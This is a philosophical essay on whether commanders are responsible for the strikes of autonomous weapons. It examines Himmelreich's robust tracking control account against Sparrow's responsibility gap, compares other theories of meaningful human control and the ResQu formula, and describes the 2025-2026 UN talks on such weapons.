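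Taken literally, "the weapon bombs some target or no target" is true in every possible world, including those in which the weapon is never deployed. The commander cannot control that, because it would be true without any order. At one point Himmelreich instead describes the probabilistic outcome as the weapon going out and bombing some target. The commander does not control that either, because the weapon might find nothing to attack. In a note to a later passage, Himmelreich adds that the commander deploys the weapon in both outcomes. The probabilistic outcome is then that the weapon goes out and bombs something or nothing, which happens exactly when the commander gives the order.

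But this is the same set of worlds as the weapon going out, because in every world where the weapon goes out, it then bombs something or nothing. So in Command 2 the commander controls the deployment of the weapon, which Sparrow never denied. Himmelreich adds that deploying such a weapon exposes people to a risk, and that a person can be responsible for exposing them. The set of worlds does not determine how large the risk is. To say that one drone is more dangerous than another, we also need to know how probable the different worlds in the set are.

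An outcome can be less specific than "the drone hits this particular target" but more specific than "the drone hits something or nothing." If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia, the operator selected the gas station and the drone selected the propane tank. Assuming that such drones reliably strike somewhere at the gas station, the operator controlled whether the station was attacked but not whether the tank was hit. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander who gives a drone narrower instructions can control a more specific outcome, even if the drone still selects the final target.

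### Three claims that cannot all be true

Many readers will feel that this lets the commander off lightly. A weapon that the commander sent out to attack people has attacked these people, so surely the commander is responsible for that and not just for some abstract risk. Himmelreich takes the objection seriously and traces it to a conflict between three claims:

1. The commander does not control the bombing of this target.
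2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of this target.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Philosophers have rejected each of them, and Himmelreich points out that each rejection is also a way to resist the responsibility gap argument.

One can argue that the commander does control this bombing by using a weaker notion of control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control, which a person can have even if they could not have done otherwise. Himmelreich thinks commanders seem to have guidance control over particular bombings.

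There are several ways to deny that responsibility requires control. Believers in resultant moral luck think people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. If two drivers are equally careless but only one hits a child, that driver is responsible for something the other is not. Defenders of a rational-relations view, such as Susan Wolf and Angela Smith, hold people responsible for what reflects their own judgements and attitudes. On this view, a commander could be responsible for a bombing because it reflected the commander's judgement about which risks were worth taking. Tracing theorists look for an earlier act that the person did control. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is responsible for the crash because they decided to drink, and a commander might be responsible for the bombing because they decided to deploy the weapon.

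Himmelreich anticipates the objection that a tracing theory still leaves a responsibility gap, because the commander is responsible only derivatively, through the earlier decision. He replies that all responsibility is derivative on such a theory, so the problem is not specific to autonomous weapons.

Himmelreich denies that the commander is responsible for the bombing of this target. This keeps him close to "internalists", who think that people are responsible only for inner things such as their attitudes and choices, and never for what happens afterwards. But he is not an internalist, because he thinks the commander may be responsible for sending out the weapon, which is not a state of mind. This gives him a clear advantage in an argument with Sparrow, because he can accept the control condition and a demanding definition of control and still find something for which the commander may be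 responsible.

Himmelreich still has to explain why so many people think the commander is responsible for the bombing itself. He argues that this intuition has two parts. The normative part concerns how we may treat the commander, for example whether we may demand an explanation. The metaphysical part concerns which event or outcome the commander is responsible for. He thinks our intuitions are clear about how to treat the commander but not about the metaphysics. We can reasonably demand that the commander justify taking the risk, because that is what the commander did. We also often speak of people being responsible for risks they took.

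This works better for some demands than for others. A military lawyer who asks why the commander sent an unreliable drone into a region full of civilians is asking about a risk. A woman who asks why her brother is dead seems to be asking about one death, and a commander who explains the decision to take the risk has not quite answered her. Himmelreich could reply that no better explanation exists, since the commander never made a decision about her brother. That may be true, but the lack of such a decision is also what troubles people about these weapons.

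### Random Killing

To support his answer, Himmelreich imagines a killer with two victims and a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. The killer starts the machine and victim 1 dies. The killer controls whether one of the two dies, but not whether victim 1 dies, since the machine might have picked victim 2.

Nobody would accept the random choice as an excuse. Himmelreich says that the killer is responsible, partly because the killer controlled the outcome that one victim or the other dies. He thinks this leaves our judgements about how to treat the killer intact. The sentence "the killer is responsible for victim 1's death" may also be true, he says, although the killer controlled only the less specific outcome. That depends on what such sentences mean, which he does not try to settle.

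This last remark is hard to reconcile with his answer to the conflict between the three claims. If the sentence about the killer is true as people ordinarily mean it, then "the commander is responsible for the bombing of this target" could be true in the same way. Himmelreich would then be accepting that claim rather than rejecting it, and explaining it by the commander's control over something less specific. That would mean responsibility for one thing can rest on control over another, and he would need to revise his control condition, which requires control over the very thing a person is responsible for.

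The killer also differs from the commander in ways that make the killer easier to hold responsible. Himmelreich discusses one difference, that the killer means harm and the commander may not. There is also a difference in outcomes, since somebody dies in every possible world in which the killer starts the machine, while the commander's drone may return without firing. The killer therefore controls whether there is a death, while the commander controls only whether there is a risk of one. It would take a separate argument to show that control over a risk is enough for responsibility.

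### Failed Rescue

In the surrender case, the commander ordered attacks on legitimate targets and the drone did the opposite of what the commander hoped. Himmelreich considers the objection that people are responsible only for outcomes that fit their plans, and he thinks it is plainly wrong for people acting alone. If the killer starts the machine hoping that it will pick victim 2, and it picks victim 1, that hope is no excuse. He thinks acting through orders is more complicated and offers another case.

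A mountain rescue commander orders rangers to try to rescue an injured climber who will die without help. Everyone knows that the rescue is dangerous. The attempt fails, and the climber and one ranger die. Himmelreich says that the commander is responsible, even if not blameworthy, because others can ask the commander to answer for the decision to take the risk. Answering for it may include apologising to those harmed. Blame would depend on facts such as what evidence the commander had and whether the decision fitted the duties of the role. A commander who was negligent or reckless would deserve blame.

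Himmelreich does not apply his definition to the two deaths, but neither satisfies it. The climber would have died without the rescue order, so clause 3 fails. The ranger would have lived without the order, but might also have lived with it, so clause 2 fails. The commander instead controls whether the rangers go up the mountain and face the danger. The ranger's family seems to have the stronger claim to an explanation, because the order put the ranger at risk, whereas the climber was already in danger and the order gave the climber a chance of survival.

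The rangers' case makes it plausible that a commander can be answerable for a mission that goes wrong. It differs from the drone case because the rangers knew the danger, while the soldiers trying to surrender had no part in the decision to expose them to a faulty drone. That difference probably gives the soldiers' families a stronger complaint, which helps Himmelreich's argument.

He also quotes R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, as saying that we must answer for harms we cause even through an innocent mistake. Duff's remark supports the idea of answerability without blame, but it applies to the harms themselves, not only to the risks that led to them. On the most natural reading, the commander would be answerable for the ranger's death itself, which is the kind of claim Himmelreich rejected in Command 2.

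### The surrendering soldiers

Himmelreich applies this to the drone that bombed surrendering soldiers because it took them for legitimate targets. The commander did not control whether the drone bombed these soldiers, but did control whether it went out and bombed some targets or none, and bombing some targets included the possibility of bombing the wrong people. He takes Random Killing and Failed Rescue to suggest that this limited control is enough to meet the control condition, and that the commander's good intentions do not remove responsibility. He thinks the same reasoning broadly covers Sparrow's aircraft, which kills soldiers it knows have surrendered, because the commander also takes the risk that a weapon will form bad aims.

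Himmelreich does not claim that outcomes affect how responsible someone is. Suppose two commanders send identical drones on identical patrols after identical checks. One drone bombs surrendering soldiers and the other finds nothing to attack. On his account, both commanders controlled the same kind of outcome and took the same risk. The commander whose drone bombed the soldiers controlled nothing that the other did not.

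This explains why Himmelreich can call the commander responsible "in a serious way" while denying responsibility for the bombing as such. It also leaves open whether there is still a responsibility gap by his own definition, which depends on whether anyone is responsible for what the machine does. The machine bombed these soldiers, and Himmelreich has declined to say that anyone is responsible for the bombing itself.

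### What Himmelreich leaves open

Himmelreich treats control as at most a partial ground of responsibility. His argument therefore removes one reason for thinking that the commander is not responsible, but it does not prove that the commander is. A proof would need a sufficient condition for responsibility, which he does not offer. He thinks that the epistemic condition is probably met, but does not regard the matter as settled. He also does not say when a commander deserves blame, so his conclusion could be true even if nobody were to blame for the deaths.

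In another note, he restricts his claim to commanders who have a real choice between deploying an autonomous weapon, which carries a risk of harm, and not deploying one, which does not. In many military decisions, civilians face some risk whatever the commander orders. A commander who keeps the drone on the ground may have to send a human pilot, who may also bomb the wrong people, or leave a village undefended. One could still say that the commander controls the risk from the drone, but Himmelreich does not develop this.

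He also asks how improbable a particular outcome can be and still count as part of a probabilistic outcome. If outcomes are just sets of worlds, there is no lower limit. The set of worlds in which the drone goes out includes some in which a freak fault sends it across a border to bomb a school. It seems wrong to hold the commander responsible for that possibility in the same way as for an ordinary targeting error, so Himmelreich needs a criterion other than set membership to distinguish them. The obvious candidate is foreseeability, which belongs to the epistemic condition.

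An army also involves collective decisions, not only one commander giving orders to one weapon. Himmelreich recognises this and leaves open how it would change his account.

Himmelreich never explains what makes a situation "relevantly similar", which is the most important gap in his definition. He notes that philosophers who use such conditionals usually set the question aside. List and Menzies leave it to context and point to differences between academic fields. Economists, for example, sometimes require a causal relation to hold regardless of how much the people involved know. Nobody has supplied a corresponding rule for commanders and drones, and the choice of rule can change the verdict in Himmelreich's own cases.

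Suppose we count only situations that match the actual one down to the position of every vehicle, the light on every roof and the state of the drone's software. A drone with a deterministic program would then pick the same target every time the commander gave the order, so the commander in Command 2 would control the bombing of that particular target. If we instead include situations with engine failure or bad weather, the commander in Command 1 no longer controls the bombing of the compound. To get Himmelreich's results, we have to exclude such disruptions but let the scene on the ground vary.

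Himmelreich wants to treat the control condition separately from the epistemic condition, which would be difficult if the rule were to count all the situations that the commander could not tell apart when giving the order. Control would then depend on knowledge. A commander with better intelligence about the region would control more specific outcomes, even if the order and the drone were the same. The rule would also need an exception for rare faults. The commander in Command 2 does not know where the vehicles are, so their positions may vary, and the bombing of a particular one is outside the commander's control. But the commander in Command 1 does not know whether the engine is about to fail either, so without an exception, engine failure would also have to count.

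### A sufficient condition doing the work of a necessary one

Himmelreich says in a note that his definition gives only a sufficient condition for control, because his argument does not need a necessary one. An outcome that passes the test is therefore under the commander's control, but one that fails it might be too.

In Command 2, however, he concludes that the commander does not control the bombing of this target, because the bombing does not follow the order in all relevantly similar situations. He says the same about the killer and victim 1. These inferences are valid only if passing the test is necessary for control as well as sufficient.

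The slip does not damage Himmelreich's main reply to Sparrow. To show that the commander controls something, Himmelreich needs only the sufficient condition, and the deployment of the weapon meets it. If the commander also controls the particular bombing in some way the condition does not capture, Sparrow's argument is weaker still. But the conflict between the three claims depends on the commander not controlling that bombing, and so does Himmelreich's reason for denying that the commander is responsible for it.

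If he declared the test necessary, he would have trouble with cases of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In one of Barrington's examples, someone breaks a window with a rock, but a bird would have flown into the window and broken it if the rock had not. The thrower still broke the window. Armies have many arrangements like this. Suppose that the commander in Command 1 has a deputy who will order the attack if the commander does not. The compound now blows up whether or not the commander gives the order, so if the test is necessary, the commander does not control the bombing. The deputy never gives an order and so does not control it either, which means that nobody controls the bombing even though the weapon bombs exactly what the commander told it to bomb.

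Himmelreich's idealised army has separate domains of control, so it has no deputy who would give the same order if the commander did not. Nozick met the problem of such backups in his theory of knowledge and tried to solve it by holding fixed the method a person uses to form a belief. Barrington shows that the problem returns whenever the backup uses the same method, as when a second person is waiting with another rock. A deputy who would give the same order to the same drone is a backup of this kind. These cases do not refute Himmelreich's test as long as it is only a sufficient condition, so he has a good reason not to make it a necessary one.

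The definition could also be read as a complete account of a special kind of control, since Himmelreich introduces it as "one way" of understanding the word. The commander would then lack robust tracking control over this bombing simply because the bombing fails the test. But the three claims conflict only if "control" means the same thing in all of them, so the second claim would have to say that responsibility requires robust tracking control. That claim is much stronger than Sparrow's assumption. Himmelreich does not argue for it, and he acknowledges that Fischer and Ravizza think a weaker kind of control is enough.

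The best repair is probably to read the denial of control as a concession. Sparrow holds that the commander does not control whom the weapon attacks. Himmelreich can grant this for the sake of argument and reply that the commander still controls whether anyone faces the risk of attack. This reply does not need a necessary condition. But if Himmelreich only concedes that the commander lacks control over the bombing, he cannot also use that as a reason for telling the soldiers' families that the commander is not responsible for the bombing itself.

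## Other accounts of control: responsiveness to reasons, limits set in advance, and measured influence

Himmelreich's definition compares whether the commander gives the order with whether the outcome occurs. How the weapon picks its targets and how well the commander understands it do not matter under this definition, but they matter most to many people who want limits on autonomous weapons. These people demand meaningful human control, which roughly means enough control for humans to remain responsible for how a weapon is used. The phrase became popular long before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

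### Guidance control and regulative control

Their theory starts from Fischer and Ravizza's work on the control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish regulative control from guidance control. Someone has regulative control over a result if they can both bring it about and prevent it, and guidance control if they bring it about in the right way, whether or not anything else could have happened.

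One of their examples is a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. Sally steers to the right, and the instructor lets her. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right. Sally cannot prevent the car from going right, so she lacks regulative control over whether it does. But she guides it there herself, for her own reasons, and seems just as responsible for the turn as if the instructor had been asleep.

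Robust tracking control is much closer to regulative control, because it requires that the outcome would not occur without the order. A deputy who would have ordered the same attack, like the driving instructor, is therefore a problem for Himmelreich's definition. Guidance control avoids this problem because it depends on how the attack actually came about.

A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism behind it, roughly the way the person came to decide, meets two requirements. First, it must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would act on it. Sally meets this requirement because she would have tried to go left if she had a good reason to, even though the instructor would have stopped her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic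 who fails it because he sees that someone in the street needs help and knows that helping would be right, but cannot leave the house. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen that method, so they cannot use the toss as an excuse.

### Tracking reasons and tracing them to a person

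Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest treating an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's requirements into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. These people may include designers and legislators as well as the commander. If there are children at the target, the weapon's sensors must detect them, and the commander's reason not to kill children must affect what the weapon does.

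The word "tracking" again comes from Nozick, and the test is still what would happen if things were different. An image classifier that was very successful at sorting photographs of wolves and huskies turned out to rely on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that recognised tanks by something equally irrelevant could have a perfect record and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect responses, so someone must decide how much reliability is enough.

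The tracing condition requires at least one person who helped to design or use the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them, or react to them in some other way, because of what the system does.

Suppose the programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders agree, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Together the two groups understand everything they need to, but no single person does, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is arguably a responsibility gap. Better training could close this gap but not Sparrow's, in which the choice belongs to the weapon and training cannot make the commander its author.

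### Where the two kinds of tracking disagree

A commander orders a reliable missile to bomb a compound at a set hour. After the launch, a school bus breaks down outside and the children go in to wait. The missile cannot detect them and bombs the compound. On Himmelreich's definition, the commander controls the bombing because the order leads to it in every relevantly similar situation. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the missile fails the tracking condition because neither the children's presence nor the commander's reason to spare them affects what it does.

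Conversely, a drone that launched itself to defend a village might respond very well to moral reasons, but under Himmelreich's definition nobody would control the result, because nobody ordered the drone to go.

Himmelreich offers a sufficient condition for control, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer necessary ones. They probably mean different things by control, since otherwise one of the accounts would be wrong about the missile, which meets the sufficient condition but fails a necessary one. Himmelreich wants to know whether the commander has enough control to be fairly held responsible for something. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want control to protect people from unreasonable risks. If control over a weapon doesn't do this, the weapon has what later writers call a control gap, even if its commander is plainly responsible for using it.

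The reasons account requires more of the machine than Himmelreich's account does. On Himmelreich's account, for the commander to control whether a drone goes out and exposes people to risk, the drone only has to stay put until it receives the order and then leave. A drone that attacked at random would meet this requirement, but to satisfy the tracking condition it would have to respond to the difference between a soldier and a child.

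The part about the commander is wrong, at least as a claim about what control requires. On Himmelreich's account, a commander needs only an available order with the right effects, and may even give it by mistake. The tracing condition is much harder to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They doubted in 2018 that commanders could assess all this in practice. But a designer might meet the tracing condition instead, and then it requires nothing of the commander. Himmelreich's account is more demanding for the commander only afterwards, when someone has to answer for the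 risk.

A further problem with the tracking condition is that "reason" can mean two things. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Most writers on meaningful human control have had something like motivating reasons in mind. Veluwenkamp argues that the system should track normative reasons, partly because manipulated people still act on their beliefs and desires but are not in control.

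The choice between motivating and normative reasons matters when the target has surrendered. Suppose a commander, believing that a column of soldiers is about to attack, sends a drone to bomb them, and the drone detects on arrival that they have surrendered. It bombs them if it tracks the commander's motivating reasons, but holds its fire if it tracks normative reasons.

The second drone is obviously the better one to have. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, to carry out an unlawful attack. They say this weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's bad reasons. If only normative reasons count, they have to withdraw that verdict, even though the commander is clearly responsible. So on Veluwenkamp's reading, the tracking condition works better as a standard for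 designing good weapons than as a condition for holding someone responsible for a crime.

### Limits fixed before launch

Nathan Wood (2026) thinks the tracking condition is a mistake. He argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people have meaningful control over many things that do not respond to reasons at all. Suppose a thermostat keeps an office cool, and a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming for a meeting. The host has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat does not respond to that reason. The host still controls the thermostat, and if the colleague falls ill, it is because the host forgot to adjust it. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air does not control where each bullet lands, but they do control the gun and are using it with criminal negligence.

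Wood argues that a commander controls an autonomous weapon through decisions made before launch. Some limits are physical, since a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. Others restrict where and when the weapon operates and what it may attack. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out. The commander might also add a camera, require all the sensors to agree before an attack, or load a list of markings that identify things the weapon must never strike. Each limit removes some possible outcomes and makes the weapon more fully an extension of the commander's will.

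Wood borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. He thinks humans need to be in the policy loop. Campaign groups such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have demanded control over each attack, which Wood regards as a ban in disguise. This requirement would rule out even defences against incoming missiles, which hardly anyone objects to.

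Suppose the anti-tank weapon hits a bulldozer. Himmelreich would say that the commander controlled the risk of this but not the attack itself. Wood says that the weapon was still under meaningful human control, because the commander understood it, took precautions and knew that such a mistake could happen. He thinks a commander who chooses a risky tool lacks control only over the outcomes. Yet he also concludes that the people who use these systems remain "authors of all outcomes". These two views are hard to reconcile with the control condition, because if responsibility for something requires control over that very thing, control over a tool does not make anyone responsible for everything it does. Wood could give up the control condition, or he could say that people are responsible for how they use the tool, which is close to Himmelreich's position.

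Wood also largely fails to address Sparrow's worry. He assumes that autonomous systems are not agents and merely execute processes, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. He makes a good case about machines like the drones now in use, but not about the weapons Sparrow had in mind.

Putting a person in charge of every attack does not guarantee control either. Wood contrasts "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a user has decided, with "will-offloading" systems, which lead users to give up their own judgement. His main example of a will-offloading system is software that recommends targets for a human to approve. People tend to trust such software too much, and seeing its recommendation first shapes how they think about everything that follows. An analyst who approves every recommended target without thinking is not deciding anything, despite being in the loop. A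 commander who has to work out in advance what an unsupervised drone might attack may exercise more judgement than that analyst.

Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent decision-support software from having this effect. By the same reasoning, careless use could turn an autonomous weapon into a will-offloading system, for example when a commander leaves all the targeting parameters at their default settings and so lets the manufacturer decide what to attack.

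### Measuring the human's share

How much an operator really contributes is something one can try to measure. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a formula. Let *Z* be what the whole system finally does, such as attacking or not attacking. Let *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ be the machine's measurements, *Y*ₐ its analysis of them and *Y*ₛ the action it selects. The human's share of causal responsibility is then:

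Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / H(*Z*)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If *Z* has possible values *z* with probabilities *p*(*z*), then H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*). The numerator is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once we know everything the machine has measured, concluded and selected. Douer and Meyer assume this remainder comes from the human. The share is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them.

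Suppose a weapon recommends attacking half of the objects it detects, and an operator makes the final decision on each. If the operator always follows the recommendation, the human share is 0, even though the operator could have refused every time. If the operator overrules one in ten recommendations to attack and one in ten recommendations not to attack, the share is 47 percent. So the share is not simply the proportion of cases in which the operator's decision prevails.

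Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets and advises a human who has separate evidence. They assumed that the human knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of its advice. They scored the ability to tell targets from non-targets by how many standard deviations separate the average readings for the two. The human share fell below 20 percent when the machine's score was more than twice the human's, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as high. The human in this model can veto any attack, but the share is small because a rational person follows the advice of a more accurate machine. Whether the human had to authorise each attack or only had the power to stop it made no difference, though the model ignores time pressure.

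This partly supports Sparrow's doubts about the pilot who shoots down an airliner because the software has marked it as a bomber. The better such software becomes, the less a sensible pilot's approval adds. This does not hold when the human and the designers have very different priorities. If an operator is far more reluctant than the designers to risk killing civilians, for instance, the human share can rise to 40 or 50 percent even when the machine's score is three times the human's.

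The final version of the model appeared in an engineering journal in 2020. Douer and Meyer proposed that later work compare the model's predictions with how people behave and extend it to decisions under time pressure.

The formula gives odd results if one reads it as a measure of control. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin over each object would get a share of 1, because the result would not depend on the machine's output. The formula also leaves out limits fixed before launch. A commander who never lets a weapon near villages has prevented many deaths, but a rule that never varies adds nothing to the uncertainty that the formula measures. Douer and Meyer claim to measure only causal responsibility, and they assume that meaningful human control requires some of it. Their formula can identify an operator whose approval is a formality, but a high share does not show that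 the operator exercised any judgement.

### Control as a matter of degree

The influence score falls as machines improve, but the formula does not show how low it must be before blaming the commander becomes unfair, as Sparrow thinks it eventually does. Having only 20 percent influence over a massacre hardly excuses a commander. A sliding scale fits Sparrow's concession that other people may share some responsibility for an outcome better than it fits his conclusion that nobody is responsible.

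On Himmelreich's account, control is all or nothing, so a commander whose order creates a one-in-fifty chance that a drone bombs a particular truck does not control that bombing. On a graded view, the commander controls it a little. Douer and Meyer compare their measure with an older one, Theil's uncertainty coefficient, which gives the proportion of the uncertainty about one thing that disappears once we know another. If the commander sends the drone out on half of all days, knowing whether the commander gave the order removes about 12 percent of the uncertainty about whether the drone bombs that truck. The figure is 100 percent when the outcome occurs exactly when the commander gives the order, as Himmelreich requires.

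If 12 percent counted as a small amount of control, Himmelreich could no longer flatly deny that the commander controls this bombing. He could then hold the commander responsible for it to some degree, which would bring him closer to what the families of the dead want to hear.

The figure depends on how often the commander gives the order. If the commander sends the drone out on nine days in ten, the figure drops to about 2 percent, although each order has the same effect as before. Measures of this kind describe a pattern over many cases, while the question after a death is usually about one order. Himmelreich's test does not depend on how often a commander gives an order, which is a good reason to keep it.

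### The patrol order

In Himmelreich's patrol case, the drone attacked a legitimate target after losing contact with its commander. A legitimate target is not enough for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who would also want to know whether the drone would have held its fire if the people there had raised a white flag. In 2018 they thought robots could not adjust to a changing battlefield well enough to begin attacks there without supervision. Also, if a ceasefire takes effect an hour after the drone loses contact, the commander has a decisive reason to call off the patrol, but the drone cannot respond to it.

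The commander could have protected the ceasefire by programming the drone to shut down after forty minutes, and Wood would count that time limit as a form of control. But such limits protect only against changes the commander has thought of. Wood also thinks that responsible use of these weapons will require narrow limits on place and time, and an order to engage legitimate targets somewhere in a large region sets almost no such limits.

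Wood would probably say that the commander has control, since he thinks careless people have control and misuse it. On his view, a vaguer order gives the commander more to answer for. On Sparrow's view, if the weapon really makes its own choices, a vaguer order leaves more of them to the weapon and so gives the commander a better excuse. This is awkward for Sparrow because it seems to reward commanders for not thinking about what they are sending out.

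Douer and Meyer's formula gives a human share of zero in the attack. No human acts after the drone loses contact, so once we know what the drone measured and selected, nothing about its choice of target remains uncertain. Sparrow would agree that the commander did not choose the target. But the calculation starts only after the drone is in the air, so it leaves out the decision to send it, which Himmelreich wants the commander to answer for.

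### The wording in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Their expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states came to see "meaningful human control" as too political. Wood quotes the group's 2025 draft, which required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The draft also required a responsible chain of command.

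The 2025 draft is closest to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, especially their tracing condition, because it requires that the people responsible for a weapon can understand what it does. Predictability would also help Wood's commanders, who have to know what a weapon might do before they can set sensible limits. The draft requires much more than the control over deployment that Himmelreich relies on, but it does not require operational control, because a weapon could meet all of the draft's requirements and still choose its own targets.

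*Box V* (2026), a statement to the talks by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports that a draft from March 2026 stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control". Sparrow and Himmelreich could both accept this, since neither holds the machine responsible. But it does not imply that any human is responsible, and they disagree about whether one is.

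On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). American and Russian diplomats had weakened it during nearly fifteen hours of revision on the final day, according to Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays an account in the *Washington Post*. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and a rule that humans must review targets identified by AI before an attack. That rule came closest to operational control because a person would have considered each target, though Douer and Meyer's result suggests that the review might often have changed very little. The cuts also moved the text away from the reasons account, because the likely effects of an unpredictable weapon are hard to understand.

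In November, the treaty's members told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members have not yet decided whether the instrument will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

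## Whether control over a risk makes anyone responsible for a particular death

Sparrow and Himmelreich agree about most of what happened when the drone bombed the surrendering soldiers. Both think that the drone cannot be responsible, that people are responsible only for what they control, and that the commander did not control whether the drone bombed these soldiers. Himmelreich concludes that the commander is "not responsible for the bombing as such", which Sparrow could accept. Sparrow never denied that the commander is responsible for sending the weapon out. They disagree about whether that responsibility is enough.

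Himmelreich describes the disagreement as larger than this. He writes that autonomous weapons raise "several serious moral quandaries" but that the responsibility gap "is not one of them". But by his own definition, a gap remains for this bombing if the commander was the last candidate for responsibility, because a human pilot who had done the same would at least have had to answer for it.

Himmelreich could avoid a responsibility gap for the bombing by adopting internalism, the view that people are responsible only for their choices and attitudes. A human pilot would then not be responsible for the bombing either, so it would no longer fit the definition of a gap. But the drone also decided to bomb, in the thin sense of "decide" that Himmelreich accepts, and even internalists would hold a human responsible for that decision. There would therefore still be a gap, for the decision instead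 of the bombing.

### A thousand patrols

Suppose the commander orders a patrol in 1,000 relevantly similar situations. In 900 of them the drone makes one lawful strike, in 80 it finds nothing to attack and flies home, and in 20 it makes one unlawful strike. One of those 20 is the bombing of the surrendering soldiers. In another 1,000 situations that differ only in that the commander gives no order, the drone stays on the ground and makes no strikes. Under Himmelreich's test, the commander controls an outcome if it occurs in all of the situations with the order and in none of those without it.

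| Outcome | With the order | Without the order | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone bombs the surrendering soldiers | 1 | 0 | No |
| The drone makes an unlawful strike | 20 | 0 | No |
| The drone makes a lawful strike | 900 | 0 | No |
| The drone makes a strike of either kind | 920 | 0 | No |
| The drone makes a strike or makes none | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| The drone goes out, and makes a strike or makes none | 1,000 | 0 | Yes |
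| The drone goes out | 1,000 | 0 | Yes |

Even the lawful strikes fail the test, although the commander wanted them and they happen nine times in ten. The description "the drone makes a strike or makes none" fails because it is also true of a drone sitting in its hangar. If the description includes deployment, as Himmelreich intends, it passes, but only because it is then true in exactly the situations in which the drone is deployed.

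Himmelreich could point out that every outcome that passes his test coincides with the order in this way. When a commander orders a reliable missile to bomb a compound, the compound blows up in exactly the situations in which the commander gives the order, yet nobody would say that blowing up the compound is the same thing as giving the order. That is right, but the order and the explosion coincide only because the missile's engine and guidance work. With a worse missile, the commander could give the order without the compound blowing up. No fault in a drone could make it go out without either striking something or striking nothing.

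The commander of an unarmed drone controls whether it goes out and either strikes something or strikes nothing, just as fully as the commander of an armed drone does. But the unarmed drone's commander exposes nobody to the risk of a strike. So control over that outcome cannot be what makes the armed drone's commander responsible for a risk.

Himmelreich should probably have said that the commander controls whether there is a risk of an unlawful strike. He sometimes says that the commander controls whether the drone *might* bomb something, which the unarmed drone could not do. With the invented numbers, he could say that the order creates a 2 percent chance of an unlawful strike. That chance exists in all 1,000 situations with the order and in none without it, so it passes the test. This description is also more informative than saying that the drone went out, because a more accurate drone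 would create a smaller chance.

It does require treating a chance as part of the situation itself, which is awkward if the drone runs a deterministic program. Someone who knew the position of every vehicle and the state of the software could then say in advance which 20 patrols would end in an unlawful strike and which 980 would not. The 2 percent figure would describe the whole set of patrols, or what the commander could know beforehand, but not any single patrol. Himmelreich could accept this, but control would then depend partly on knowledge, which he wants to avoid.

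### Relaxing the test

The test may be too strict, since no real weapon works every time. If it only required an outcome to follow the order in nine situations out of ten, the commander would control the lawful strikes but not the unlawful ones, which follow the order in only 20 situations out of 1,000. The commander would control unlawful strikes only if the drone carried them out on nearly every patrol.

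Himmelreich could also relax the test by leaving rare malfunctions out of the comparison, as he has to do when he assumes that the missile is reliable. But the 20 unlawful strikes are the rare malfunctions here, so leaving them out would remove the risk he wants the commander to answer for. He is better off keeping the strict test and accepting that the commander on patrol duty controls no strike.

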